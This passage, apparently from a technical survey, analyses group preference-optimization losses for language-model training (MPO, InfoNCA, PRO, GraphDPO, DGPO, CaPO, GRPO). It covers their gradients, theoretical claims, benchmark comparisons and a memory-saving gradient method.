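| Exact Plackett-Luce | Both preferred responses rank above both dispreferred ones | 23% |
| Softmax | Each preferred response beats all of $N$, as if the two events were independent | 17% |
| Mult-DPO | Two independent picks give each preferred response once | 15% |
| All-pairs | Preferred responses win all four comparisons, as if these were independent | 12% |

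The all-pairs figure is too low because the comparisons aren't independent: a response preferred to one alternative is more likely to be preferred to another. Zhu and colleagues criticize all-pairs training for this reason. They also object to averaging the dispreferred rewards inside the sigmoid, because the result doesn't correspond to the probability of any ranking. The mean-margin loss, which averages on both sides, has the same weakness.

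The exact likelihood pushes the preferred response with reward 0.0 upward about twice as strongly as the one with reward 1.0 (0.65 compared with 0.33). All-pairs and softmax also push the response with reward 0.0 more strongly, while MPO pushes the other one more strongly. This doesn't mean that all-pairs and softmax train better models, since the Plackett-Luce model may itself be a poor description of how people judge long answers.

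Of these losses, Mult-DPO most strongly favors the preferred response with the lower reward. It pushes preferred response $i$ up by $1-k\,e^{\hat r_i}/(A+B)$, which is 0.67 for the lower one and only 0.09 for the higher one. If the higher reward rose to 1.5, that response's share of $A+B$ would exceed one half and the loss would push it down. The loss therefore pulls the preferred responses toward equal rewards, even though the labels impose no order within $P$.

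### Whether more responses reduce bias

Gupta and colleagues argue that larger groups make a model less biased. They consider some measurable property of a response, such as its length or politeness, and define alignment bias as the gap between the property's average in the trained model's responses and its average over all acceptable responses. According to their theorem, the expected bias with $k$ preferred responses per prompt is at most

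$$\frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sqrt{k}},$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest standard deviation of the property among acceptable responses to any prompt. If the lengths of acceptable answers have a standard deviation of 100 tokens, the limit is 100 tokens with one preferred response, 50 with four and 25 with 16.

The proof uses the standard result that the average of $k$ independent samples has an error proportional to $1/\sqrt{k}$. It then assumes that the trained model's average equals the average of the preferred responses in the data. The listed assumptions don't justify this step, because they imply only that the model could represent the true distribution with enough data, not that training on this loss would lead it there.

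The proof doesn't use the loss or the dispreferred responses, so it would also apply to supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, which does aim to match their average. A contrastive loss aims to widen the margin between preferred and dispreferred responses. If preferred responses average 200 tokens and dispreferred ones average 150, a policy may be able to widen the margin by favoring responses much longer than 200 tokens.

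The samples also have to be independent draws from the acceptable responses, but ratings determine which responses are preferred. If a judge likes long answers, each additional preferred response will also tend to be too long, and the bias will remain however large $k$ is. With UltraFeedback, $k$ can't exceed 3 because at least one of the four responses is at or below the mean rating.

Even if all the assumptions held, the theorem would be little evidence about the value of groups. Its bias is an average over all prompts, so independent errors on different prompts largely cancel. With one preferred response to each of 60,000 prompts, the standard error in the length example would be about 0.4 tokens, far below the theorem's limit of 100.

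Leng and colleagues make a more convincing argument for the all-pairs loss. Its gradient is always the average of the gradients DPO would get by picking one preferred and one dispreferred response at random from each group, so it points the same way on average but without the noise from choosing a pair. In the four-response example, a random pair leaves out the preferred response with reward 0.0 half the time, giving it no upward push. Otherwise, the push is 0.378 or 0.622, depending on which dispreferred response it is paired with. The average is 0.25, the same as the push from the all-pairs loss.

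The result is exact, but it compares the two methods prompt by prompt. A group of 16 responses to one prompt uses as many responses as eight pairs from eight different prompts, and the eight pairs would also average out differences between prompts. The argument therefore supports using groups mainly when prompts are scarce or the extra responses are already available. The result also means that all-pairs has the same objective as DPO with random pairs, along with any flaws in it.

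### No finite target and no fixed level

Gupta and colleagues also prove a lemma about where MPO training ends. The loss reaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, only as the probability of every dispreferred response approaches zero. The table of formulas shows why. The downward push on a dispreferred response is $e^{\hat r_j}/(A+B)$, which is positive for any finite rewards. They present this as an advantage because it encourages a clear separation between the sets. (InfoNCA, a related loss based on ratings, instead has a target distribution over the responses.)

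MPO has no finite target because widening the gap always lowers the loss, as it does in DPO when all the labels for a pair agree. The same is true of the mean-margin, all-pairs and softmax losses. Adding responses doesn't create disagreement that would limit the gap, because each response is in only one of the sets.

The lemma does not determine what happens to the preferred responses. Their probabilities may also approach zero, as long as those of the dispreferred responses fall much faster. For example, with β = 0.1, log-ratios of −100 for the preferred responses and −1,000 for the dispreferred ones would make all four losses almost zero.

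This is possible because group losses, like DPO, do not change when the same constant $c$ is added to every reward in the group. In MPO and the softmax loss, both $A$ and $B$ are multiplied by $e^c$, which cancels. The other two losses contain only differences between rewards or between averages, so $c$ cancels there too. In the four-response example with β = 0.1, subtracting 20 nats from every log-ratio would make all four responses much less probable than under the reference model without changing any loss or push.

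As in DPO, the invariance comes from the need to cancel the normalizer $Z(x)$. Asadi and colleagues show that for a list of responses, $Z(x)$ multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax equally, so it cancels. Any other factor common to the whole group also cancels, including one that makes every response less probable. Even 16 long responses are a negligible fraction of what a model could write, so a group can lose probability to responses outside it, as a pair can.

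Overlapping gradients can therefore cause likelihood displacement in groups as well as in pairs. Suppose there are two preferred and two dispreferred responses, with the gradient lengths from the earlier example (1 for preferred and 2 for dispreferred) and a cosine of 0.6 between any two gradients. At the start, MPO, mean-margin and all-pairs push each response with a strength of 0.25. A preferred response gains 0.25 from its own push and 0.15 from the push on the other preferred response, but loses 0.6 from the pushes on the two dispreferred ones. The net loss is 0.2 for each preferred response and 1.0 for each dispreferred one.

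Group contrast therefore doesn't calibrate rewards by itself. It determines which responses should have higher rewards, but sets neither the level of the rewards nor a finite distance between them. The invariance allows the rewards of preferred responses to rise or fall. Chen, Tan and colleagues saw them rise steadily on music recommendations, while Leng and colleagues saw them fall under all four losses when training a chat model. To control the level, a group loss needs an additional term, such as the NLL term on preferred responses that Leng and colleagues include by default.

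## Using scores and rankings within a group

Sorting responses into a preferred and a dispreferred set discards much of the information in their ratings. With the earlier ratings of 4.8, 4.6, 3.0 and 1.5, preferring a response to the one rated 3.0 counts the same as preferring it to the one rated 1.5. Several losses keep more of this information, some by using the size of the ratings and others by using only their order. This choice determines how sensitive they are to noisy scores and arbitrary scales.

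### Soft labels from ratings

InfoNCA, which Chen, He and colleagues introduced together with NCA, also starts from a guessing game. Someone draws one response from the ideal policy $\pi^*$ and the rest from the reference model, shuffles them, and asks which one came from the ideal policy. The chance that it was response $i$ is proportional to $\pi^*(y_i\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)$, and therefore to $e^{R_i/\alpha}$, where $R_i$ is its rating and α is the strength of the KL penalty. The normalizer cancels. InfoNCA uses these chances as labels and fits the policy's implicit rewards to them by cross-entropy:

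$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCA}} = -\sum_i p_i\log q_i, \qquad p_i=\frac{e^{R_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{R_j/\alpha}}, \qquad q_i=\frac{e^{\hat r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\hat r_j}}.$$

As α approaches zero, the label of the highest-rated response approaches 1 and the others approach 0. With two responses, the loss then becomes $-\log\sigma(\hat r_w-\hat r_l)$, which is the DPO loss. A larger α keeps the labels soft. For example, ratings of 9 and 8 with α = 1 give labels of 73% and 27%, which has the same effect as 73% of annotators preferring the first response and 27% the second. The loss is then lowest when the margin $\hat r_w-\hat r_l$ is 1, whereas the DPO loss keeps decreasing as the margin grows.

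The push on response $i$ is $p_i-q_i$, so training stops when the implicit rewards of any two responses differ by $(R_i-R_j)/\alpha$. Unlike MPO, InfoNCA therefore sets a finite target for every gap between implicit rewards, but it does not fix their overall level. Chen, He and colleagues saw likelihood fall with InfoNCA, as it did with DPO.

Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, call this stopping point suboptimal. They suggest that the policy's probabilities may need to match the softmax of the ratings, rather than the ratios of those probabilities to the reference model's. This objection seems mistaken. The optimal RLHF policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor that depends on the reward, so the ratios should match the softmax.

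The temperature α determines how much of the rating detail survives:

| α | Label for 4.8 | Label for 4.6 | Label for 3.0 | Label for 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 41% | 8% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Chen, He and colleagues describe their ratings as running from 0 to 10 and use α = 0.01 by default. Their published code divides the ratings by α without rescaling them. Unless they rescaled the ratings beforehand, the default version is the softmax loss with one preferred response, and it initially pushes the response rated 4.6 down as hard as the one rated 1.5. InfoNCA's lead over DPO on MT-Bench (7.63 to 7.34) would then come from the additional responses rather than the size of the ratings. Performance also depended less on α than on β, which is another hint that the soft labels contributed little.

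Adding a point to every rating for a prompt doesn't change the labels, so a judge can be stricter on some prompts than on others without doing harm. But the units matter, because multiplying all ratings by ten is the same as dividing α by ten. A smaller α also amplifies rating errors. A half-point error changes the odds between two responses by a factor of 1.6 at α = 1 and by a factor of 148 at α = 0.1.

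The labels in a group always add up to 1, so four bad answers get as much total weight as four good ones. In the exact version of the loss, bad groups would get less weight, because $Z(x)$ averages over everything the reference model might write. Using more responses per prompt gives a better estimate of that average.

### A bonus for unusual ratings

Weighted MPO keeps the split at the mean but adds a bonus to each implicit reward:

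$$\hat r_i' = \hat r_i + \alpha_w\,|R_i-\bar R|,$$

where $\bar R$ is the mean rating for the prompt. Gupta and colleagues reason that exceptionally good and exceptionally bad responses are the most informative, and that the bonus gives them more influence.

This is true of bad responses but only partly true of good ones. Let $t_i=e^{\hat r_i'}$, and let $A$ and $B$ now be the sums of $t_i$ over the preferred and dispreferred sets. As in plain MPO, the total push on each set is $B/(A+B)$, and each response's share of it is proportional to its $t_i$.

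A bonus on a dispreferred response always increases the downward push on it and the total push on each set. A bonus on a preferred response gives that response a larger share of the upward push, but it lowers the loss and shrinks the total push, as if the policy already favored the response. If $t_i$ is the response's own term, $a$ is the sum of the other preferred terms, and $B$ is the sum of the dispreferred terms, the push on the response grows only until $t_i=\sqrt{a(a+B)}$ and then declines. When the response is alone in the preferred set, $a$ is zero and any bonus weakens the push on it.

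The table shows the pushes at the start of training for the four ratings, with $\alpha_w=1$:

| Bonus | Rated 4.8 | Rated 4.6 | Rated 3.0 | Rated 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain MPO) | +0.250 | +0.250 | −0.250 | −0.250 |
| Absolute distance from the mean | +0.310 | +0.253 | −0.103 | −0.460 |
| Signed distance from the mean | +0.055 | +0.045 | −0.082 | −0.018 |

Here the absolute bonus works as Gupta and colleagues intended, because the response farthest from the mean is a bad one. With ratings of 4.8, 2, 2 and 2, the bonus cuts the push on the outstanding response from 0.75 to 0.43. With ratings of 4, 4, 4 and 1, it raises the push on the bad response from 0.25 to 0.60. Weighted MPO therefore puts more emphasis on prompts with one very bad answer and less on those with one very good answer. With only two responses, both are equally far from the mean, so the bonuses cancel and the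 loss is ordinary DPO.

The last row comes from an appendix to the same paper, which defines the bonus by the signed distance from the mean, so it is negative for dispreferred responses. Training then disfavors the worst response least, although the appendix states that it disfavors a response more strongly the farther it is below the mean. For a pair, a larger rating gap reduces the margin that training requires, which is the opposite of DPO with an offset. The main text and the published code use the absolute distance.

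In that code, the bonus is the distance multiplied by β and divided by a constant α. On Mistral-7B, the length-controlled win rate was 20.3% with α = 0.1 but 14.4% with α = 0.01. Gupta and colleagues attribute the drop to rating differences that had become too small to matter. In their code, however, the lower α makes the bonus ten times stronger. If the bonus had been too weak, the score should also have been close to plain MPO's 18.4%, so a strong bonus probably does harm. With α = 0.1 and their usual β of 0.01, the bonus changes none of the pushes in the four-response example by more than 8%.

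Gupta and colleagues consider the method robust to noise in middling ratings, since responses near the mean get almost no bonus. But these responses still affect training, and a small rating error can reverse the direction in which training pushes them. With ratings of 4.8, 3.6, 3.0 and 2.6, the mean is 3.5 and the second response is in the preferred set. If the judge had rated it 3.3, it would be in the dispreferred set. Larger errors are worse because a good response with a very low rating gets a large bonus, so training pushes it down strongly. The bonus also depends on the units of the ratings, so changing the reward model requires retuning it.

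### Losses for complete rankings

A ranking loss avoids the problem of units by using only the order. Under the Plackett-Luce model of successive picks, the probability of the order $y_1\succ y_2\succ\dots\succ y_K$ is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{K}\frac{e^{\hat r_i}}{\sum_{j\ge i}e^{\hat r_j}}.$$

Preference ranking optimization (PRO) trains on the negative logarithm of this probability. At the start, it pushes the responses rated 4.8 and 4.6 up with strengths of 0.75 and 0.42, and those rated 3.0 and 1.5 down with strengths of 0.08 and 1.08. The response rated 1.5 gets the strongest push because it loses every pick.

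Any change to the rating scale that preserves the order leaves this loss unchanged. However, the gap of 0.2 between the top two responses also counts as much as the gap of 1.5 between the bottom two. A rating error of 0.3 could reverse the order of the top two and swap the pushes the loss gives them, whereas it would change InfoNCA's labels only moderately at α = 1.

Listwise preference optimization (LiPO) compares responses in pairs and weights each pair by how much swapping the two would change a measure of ranking quality. This weighting comes from research on search engines. Such measures usually count mistakes near the top of the list more heavily.

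Both methods require a strict order, even when the scores contain ties. This is a serious limitation in mathematics and programming, where a checker may mark many answers simply as right or wrong. *Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from APPS, a set of programming problems. Of eight programs, two pass all the tests, three pass 60% and three pass none. A ranking loss has to put the three failed programs in an arbitrary order. At the start of training, it would push them down with average strengths of 0.03, 0.10 and 0.25 per pick, although they are equally bad.

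### Partial orders

Liu and colleagues propose GraphDPO, which compares each response only with those that are strictly worse. In the graph that gives the method its name, arrows run from better responses to worse ones, and tied responses have no arrow between them. If $W(i)$ is the set of responses worse than response $i$, its loss is

$$\ell_i = -\log\frac{e^{\hat r_i}}{e^{\hat r_i}+\sum_{j\in W(i)}e^{\hat r_j}},$$

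and the total is the average over all responses that beat at least one other. In the programming example, the two perfect programs initially get an upward push of 0.17 each, the three partial successes 0.09 each, and the three failures a downward push of 0.21 each. A partial success gains probability because the push for beating the failures outweighs the push for losing to the perfect programs.

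For a strict ranking, the GraphDPO loss is the average of the Plackett-Luce terms. For only two levels, such as right and wrong, it is identical to the softmax loss. It is therefore new only when there are ties and at least three levels.

Liu and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3-4B on eight fresh responses per prompt. An optional term adds a reference solution from the dataset as the best response and gives it a higher weight early in training. The table shows percentage scores averaged over several runs. SWEPO is the earlier name for weighted MPO, and GRPO is a reinforcement learning method.

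| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 85.59 | 84.00 | 68.67 |
| DPO, best and worst response | 87.05 | 82.70 | 68.35 |
| PRO | 88.82 | 82.30 | 68.84 |
| LiPO | 89.65 | 85.40 | 68.96 |
| MPO | 89.98 | 84.50 | 67.72 |
| SWEPO | 91.29 | 85.00 | 67.38 |
| GraphDPO | 92.42 | 87.40 | 72.93 |
| GraphDPO with reference solution | 92.75 | 88.87 | 73.76 |

The paper emphasizes the margins in the last row, but the other preference methods had no reference solutions. Without reference solutions, GraphDPO leads the best alternative by 1.1, 2.0 and 4.0 points. The first two tests have only right and wrong answers, so those results really compare the softmax loss with MPO, which it outscores by 2.4 and 2.9 points. This fits their gradients, since MPO gives little push to preferred responses that lag behind. For all the methods, some of the gain over the starting model may come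 from learning to finish within the token limit. The mathematics model usually reasons at length, but responses on MATH could have at most 2,000 tokens, and it scored only 32.8% on MATH-500 before training.

How a method handles ties seems to matter. With two responses per prompt, PRO and GraphDPO are both ordinary DPO except when the responses tie. In a comparison with one run per method, PRO scored 86.7% on GSM8K and GraphDPO scored 88.8%. If a model solves a problem 85% of the time, about three quarters of its response pairs are ties, and PRO trains on an arbitrary preference for each of them.

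The evidence that deeper graphs help is weaker. On APPS problems where the starting model's eight programs reached two, three, or four or more levels, GraphDPO improved the pass rate by 16.8, 25.9 and 36.2 points. These gains are measured against the starting model, so training with another loss might show the same pattern. The grouping is also questionable, because Liu and colleagues report that only 47% of the 400 problems had at least two levels, yet they count 329 in the two-level group. That group must include about 210 problems with just one level, where the starting model's programs all performed the same.

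The scale of the scores doesn't affect GraphDPO, but the method needs tied scores. A reward model's scores rarely tie exactly, so GraphDPO would turn them into a full ranking based on even tiny differences. To avoid this, users would first have to group the scores into levels. The method can also give uncertain comparisons fractional weights, but Liu and colleagues didn't test this or train on noisy human preferences.

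### A learned consistency weight

*DGPO* (2026) introduces directional-groupwise preference optimization, which learns its weights from the responses instead of taking them from a judge. Its data come from 817 mathematics problems. For each problem, a language model wrote a reverse question. If the problem gives a total and asks for the average, for example, the reverse question might give the average and ask for the total. Another model solved each question in three ways. The three solutions to the question used as the prompt form the preferred set, and the three solutions to the other question form the dispreferred set.

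A small added network estimates the probability $d$ that a solution fits the direction of the question, along with a variance $v$ that expresses its uncertainty. With $\ell$ for a solution's average log-probability per token, the group scores are

$$A^+=\tau_+\log\sum_{i\in P}d_i\,e^{-v_i}\,e^{\ell_i/\tau_+}, \qquad A^-=\tau_-\log\sum_{j\in N}(1-d_j)\,e^{-v_j}\,e^{\ell_j/\tau_-},$$

where $\tau_+$ and $\tau_-$ are temperatures. The loss is $-\log\sigma(\lambda(A^+-A^-))$ for a constant λ. The weights reduce the influence of solutions that seem to be in the wrong set, which could help with label errors. The uncertainty has little direct effect, because the variance of a probability can't exceed 0.25 and the factor $e^{-v}$ therefore can't fall below 0.78.

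The method for learning these weights has a flaw. Lowering $A^-$ reduces the loss, and raising $d$ for the dispreferred solutions lowers $A^-$, so the main loss trains the network to rate wrong-direction solutions as consistent. Only a separate penalty counteracts this, by pulling $d$ toward 0 for dispreferred solutions and toward 1 for preferred ones.

On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, DGPO raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 22.0% to 24.7%. β-DPO, the best of three other DPO variants, reached 22.9%. However, 2.0 of the 2.7 points came from AIME 2025, where the model went from solving none of the 30 problems to solving three. Without AIME, the averages are 27.5% before training, 28.4% for DGPO and 28.6% for β-DPO. Removing the network lowered the five-benchmark average to 21.8%, but most of that drop also came from AIME. Supervised fine-tuning on the reverse problems alone reached 25.2%, slightly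 more than DGPO.

### Selecting responses and controlling length

A model can easily generate hundreds of responses to a prompt, but Gupta and colleagues note that processing all of them in the loss takes a lot of compute. Their follow-up method, active multi-preference optimization (AMPO, 2025), selects which responses to contrast. MPO already uses a simple form of selection in its on-policy experiments. The model writes five responses per prompt, a reward model scores them, and MPO leaves out the one with the middle score.

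Selecting the highest and lowest scores also selects the largest scoring errors. Suppose all the responses are equally good and the reward model's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest and lowest scores will be about 2.3 points apart in a group of five and 5 points apart in a group of 100. Larger groups therefore require a more accurate reward model, or a selection rule that considers more than the score.

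Length can distort a group loss in a similar way. An implicit reward sums log-ratios over all tokens, so if every token gains 0.05 nats, a 100-token response has a log-ratio of 5 and a 600-token response has one of 30. At β = 0.1, the longer response would get 92% of the upward push that MPO gives the two responses. REFA, another group method, adds length control. DGPO divides each log-probability by the response's length, and Gupta and colleagues tested a version of MPO that does the same and drops the reference model, as SimPO does. Liu and colleagues keep the sum, arguing that it discourages verbosity without an explicit penalty.

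### Win rates instead of raw scores

Calibrated preference optimization (CaPO) combines a target for the margin with information from a whole group. *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025) developed it for image generators, which often have several reward models, such as one for beauty and one for fidelity to the prompt. The reward models' scores can have very different ranges, so a plain sum may mainly reflect the one with the widest range.

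CaPO replaces each score with an expected win rate, the chance that an image beats another image from the untrained generator for the same prompt. It estimates this by averaging pairwise comparisons under the reward model. With the Bradley-Terry formula for each comparison, the win rate and the loss for a pair are

$$u_i=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma(R_i-R_j), \qquad \mathcal{L}=\big(\hat r_i-\hat r_j-(u_i-u_j)\big)^2.$$

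This is the IPO loss with a target that varies by pair, whereas IPO assumes a win-rate difference of 0.5 every time.

CaPO converts scores of 4.8, 4.6, 3.0 and 1.5 into win rates of 79%, 75%, 38% and 9%. At β = 0.1, the target log-ratio margin is 0.4 nats between the top two and 7.0 nats between the best and the worst, whereas IPO would set 5 nats for both pairs. If another reward model gave scores ten times as large, CaPO's targets would be 2.5 and 9.6 nats. Matching the raw score differences would require 2 and 33 nats with the first reward model and 20 and 330 with the second. CaPO is therefore much less sensitive to the scale of the scores, though its targets still depend on it. It also limits the effect of an inaccurate score, because win rates can differ by at most 1, which keeps the target from exceeding 1/β, or 10 nats here.

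### Group relative policy optimization

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) also compares several responses to the same prompt, but it is a form of reinforcement learning. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) describes it as PPO without the critic, an additional network that estimates how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's mean as the estimate instead. The policy writes $K$ responses, and each gets an advantage

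$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\text{standard deviation of the ratings}}.$$

The update pushes a response's log-probability up or down in proportion to its advantage. For ratings of 4.8, 4.6, 3.0 and 1.5, the pushes, averaged over the group, are +0.25, +0.21, −0.09 and −0.37. Both GRPO and weighted MPO subtract the mean, but in GRPO a response farther from the mean always gets a stronger push, whether it is good or bad. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the units irrelevant, but it magnifies noise when the responses are nearly equal. Ratings of 4.8, 4.7, 4.7 and 4.6 give the first response an advantage of 1.41, compared with 0.99 for the top response in the earlier group.

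GRPO's connection to DPO is clearest when the reward is simply right or wrong. If $m$ responses are correct and $n$ are wrong, and the usual limit on the size of updates isn't active, the update direction is

$$\frac{\sqrt{mn}}{K}\,\big(\bar s_+-\bar s_-\big),$$

where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average gradients of the log-probabilities of the correct and wrong responses. This is exactly the direction of the mean-margin loss. Only the weight differs. With eight responses, GRPO's weight is 0.5 if four are correct and 0.33 if one or seven are. The mean-margin loss starts at 0.5 in every case, and its weight fades as the margin between the implicit rewards grows. GRPO's weight depends only on how many responses are correct, and it falls to zero once the policy always succeeds.

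*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) uses this formula to prove that GRPO and DPO are "pairwise equivalent", meaning that both gradients are positively weighted averages of the same differences between correct-response and wrong-response gradients. This is a weak form of equivalence that also holds for MPO and the other basic group losses, since each pushes preferred responses up and dispreferred ones down by equal totals. The resulting model still depends on the weights, the use of fresh responses, and GRPO's separate KL penalty.

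*It Takes Two* (2025) used the link to DPO to argue for smaller groups. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it found that GRPO with two responses per prompt matched GRPO with 16. One correct and one wrong response have advantages of +1 and −1, which gives a DPO-style contrast, so a precise estimate of the mean may be unnecessary. The guide estimates that smaller groups make training about four times faster, assuming that generation takes 60% of the time. But generating an eighth as many responses would make training only 2.1 times faster, so a fourfold speedup would also require savings in the rest of training.

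Small groups are less suitable for hard problems, because two wrong responses provide no signal. If the model succeeds 10% of the time, a pair contains one correct and one wrong response in 18% of cases, while a group of 16 contains both kinds in 81%. But if the total is fixed at 16 responses, eight pairs from different problems of this difficulty would include 1.4 mixed pairs on average, so the larger group mainly helps when there are few problems to train on.

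## What experiments with groups of responses found

Group losses train on responses that DPO leaves out. Three studies tested this approach, and all three report that it produces a better model. The measured gain depends on which pairs DPO was trained on, which reward model labeled the data, and which tests are included.

### From two responses to four

Chen, He and colleagues trained the supervised version of Zephyr on UltraFeedback. InfoNCA and NCA used all four responses to each prompt, as did two extensions of DPO. The first extension paired the best response with each of the other three, and the second added up the DPO losses for all six possible pairs. People compared the models' answers to the MT-Bench questions with those of a DPO model trained on one pair per prompt.

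| Method | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval, first version | Human preference over one-pair DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best response and a random one | 7.34 | 90.6% | – |
| DPO, best response against each other one | 7.22 | 91.6% | 58.1% |
| DPO, all six pairs | 7.38 | 90.3% | 48.1% |
| InfoNCA | 7.63 | 92.4% | 56.9% |
| NCA | 7.52 | 90.3% | 59.4% |

The human percentages are all consistent with a total of 160 judgments, which would give each a standard error of about 4 points. If so, NCA's lead over DPO is probably real, but the data aren't precise enough to rank NCA, InfoNCA and the best-against-rest version of DPO. Chen, He and colleagues call training on all six pairs harmful, but its scores are so close to DPO's that it is safer to say it brought no gain.

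The DPO model in the top row is Zephyr itself, which Tunstall and colleagues had trained with their own settings, so a cleaner comparison keeps the best response and varies only the number of others. With two responses, InfoNCA is practically DPO, and it scored 7.38 on MT-Bench and 90.7% on AlpacaEval. With three it scored 7.59 and 90.2%, and with four 7.63 and 92.4%. NCA went from 7.32 and 89.9% with two responses to 7.52 and 90.3% with four. The gains are modest, given a standard error of about 1 point on AlpacaEval, but four responses also beat two across a range of values for α and β. InfoNCA stayed closer to the starting model than DPO did, with a KL divergence of 0.47 compared with 0.53, so moving further from that model doesn't explain its higher score.

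### MPO on stored responses

Gupta and colleagues tested MPO on the same dataset with two starting models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, both fine-tuned on chat data. The table gives the length-controlled (LC) and raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and the win rate on Arena-Hard, in percent:

| Method | Mistral, LC | Mistral, raw | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Llama, LC | Llama, raw | Llama, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
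| DPO | 16.6 | 13.8 | 12.7 | 16.9 | 14.1 | 18.5 |
| DPO, all six pairs | 14.9 | 11.7 | 8.8 | 16.3 | 13.1 | 13.7 |
| InfoNCA | 14.8 | 10.8 | 9.7 | 15.9 | 12.9 | 14.8 |
| MPO, best response against the rest | 15.2 | 11.5 | 10.1 | 17.3 | 13.5 | 15.9 |
| MPO, split at the mean | 18.4 | 14.4 | 13.2 | 18.4 | 15.1 | 18.4 |
| Weighted MPO | 20.3 | 14.9 | 12.8 | 20.1 | 15.6 | 18.5 |

MPO leads DPO by 1.8 and 1.5 points on the length-controlled score, and weighted MPO leads by 3.7 and 3.2. The raw win rates rose much less, by 1.5 points at most, and the Arena-Hard scores stayed within half a point of DPO's. The models may have learned to write shorter answers of about the same quality, which the length correction rewards. The extra gain from weighting is also hard to attribute to the weights, because the bonus barely changes the pushes at Gupta and colleagues' settings, and a score near 20% on this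 benchmark has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

Adding only dispreferred responses didn't help much. The best-against-rest version of MPO uses one preferred response and three dispreferred ones, and InfoNCA with a small α has nearly the same loss. On Mistral, both scored below DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. MPO beat DPO on these tests only when responses were split at the mean, which allows more than one preferred response. This seems to contradict Chen, He and colleagues, who saw scores rise from two to four responses, but they used different tests. On MT-Bench, the Mistral results of the two studies agree. Gupta and colleagues report 6.7 for DPO, 7.0 for InfoNCA, 7.1 for best-against-rest and 7.2 for ordinary MPO. On Llama, DPO scored 7.7 and the three group methods scored 7.5 or 7.6.

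Gupta and colleagues ran DPO and the group methods themselves but copied most of their other baseline results from *SimPO*. They left out SimPO's own results, which were better than MPO's. SimPO started from the same kind of Mistral model, used one pair per prompt, and reached a length-controlled win rate of 21.5%, a raw win rate of 20.8% and an Arena-Hard score of 16.6%. On this evidence, changing how the loss measures reward improved Mistral more than doubling the number of responses did.

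### Labels from a stronger reward model

MPO's best results came from on-policy training. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 49.0% and weighted MPO reached 52.1%, compared with 40.3% for the DPO baseline. The gap between MPO and DPO was larger on Arena-Hard, where MPO scored 46.2% and DPO 32.6%.

This time Gupta and colleagues copied the DPO scores as well. PairRM had labeled the DPO model's pairs, while a stronger reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored the responses for MPO. A change of labeler alone can close a gap as large as MPO's 8.7-point lead. SimPO's score on the same Llama model rose from 44.7% to 53.7% when its developers replaced PairRM with ArmoRM, a better reward model. In the experiments by Fan and colleagues described earlier, pairs from a stronger reward model raised DPO's score by 11.7 points, from 40.2% to 51.9%.

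On Mistral-7B-Instruct, better labels apparently weren't enough for MPO to match SimPO. MPO scored 28.2%, slightly above the copied DPO score of 26.8%, but SimPO had reached 32.1% with PairRM's labels.

The same problem may affect an experiment with three rounds of training, each on fresh responses. On Llama, MPO's length-controlled win rate rose from 44.6% after the first round to 53.8% after the third. Gupta and colleagues compared this with results from the SPPO paper. SPPO, in which a model improves by competing with its own earlier versions, rose from 31.7% to 38.8%. MPO finished 15.0 points ahead, but it already led by 12.8 after the first round, as one would expect if its labels were better from the start. On Mistral, by contrast, the lead grew from 1.2 to 4.9 points.

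The comparisons that Gupta and colleagues ran entirely themselves are more informative:

- On Llama, the win rate rose steadily as they increased the number of responses per prompt from two to eight. Part of this may come from having a larger pool to choose from. If ratings follow a normal distribution, the better half of eight responses averages 0.73 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.56 for the better of two.
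- On Mistral, MPO with 25% of the prompts had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO with 50%. At four responses per prompt instead of two, both runs used the same number of responses, so extra responses were worth at least as much as extra prompts.
- MPO was also ahead of DPO on Mistral at every point when both had trained for the same amount of time, even though each MPO step takes longer.

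### Fitting sixteen responses into memory

Memory limits group size. Training stores the intermediate results of the forward pass (the activations) until the backward pass has used them to compute the gradient. In a group loss, each response's contribution to the gradient depends on the rewards of the others, so a simple implementation runs the whole group through the model before starting the backward pass and has to hold the activations of all the responses at once. In tests by Leng and colleagues with OLMo-3-7B, this often exhausted the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100 processor when groups were large or responses long.

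Their solution uses the chain rule, which splits the gradient of any group loss into one term per response:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L} = \sum_i c_i\,\nabla_\theta\hat r_i, \qquad c_i=\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\hat r_i}.$$

Each coefficient $c_i$ is a single number, the push on response $i$ with its sign reversed. Computing the coefficients requires the rewards of the whole group but no activations. A training step then works as follows:

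1. The policy scores every response without storing activations. Together with the reference model's log-probabilities, this gives the implicit rewards.
2. The formula for the loss turns the rewards into coefficients. In the earlier four-response example, the all-pairs coefficient of the leading preferred response is −0.140.
3. The policy processes the responses again, one at a time. For each, the program computes the gradient of the coefficient times the reward, adds it to a running total and frees the activations. The coefficients stay fixed during this pass.
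4. The optimizer updates the weights once, using the total. The next step starts with new coefficients.

The total is the exact gradient of the group loss at the current weights, so an optimizer such as AdamW makes the same update as with the simple implementation, apart from rounding. Leng and colleagues checked this on a 0.6-billion-parameter model using 16-bit arithmetic. At the first step, the two gradients had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96, and usually above 0.98. An optimizer that uses second derivatives could behave differently, because the method preserves only first derivatives.

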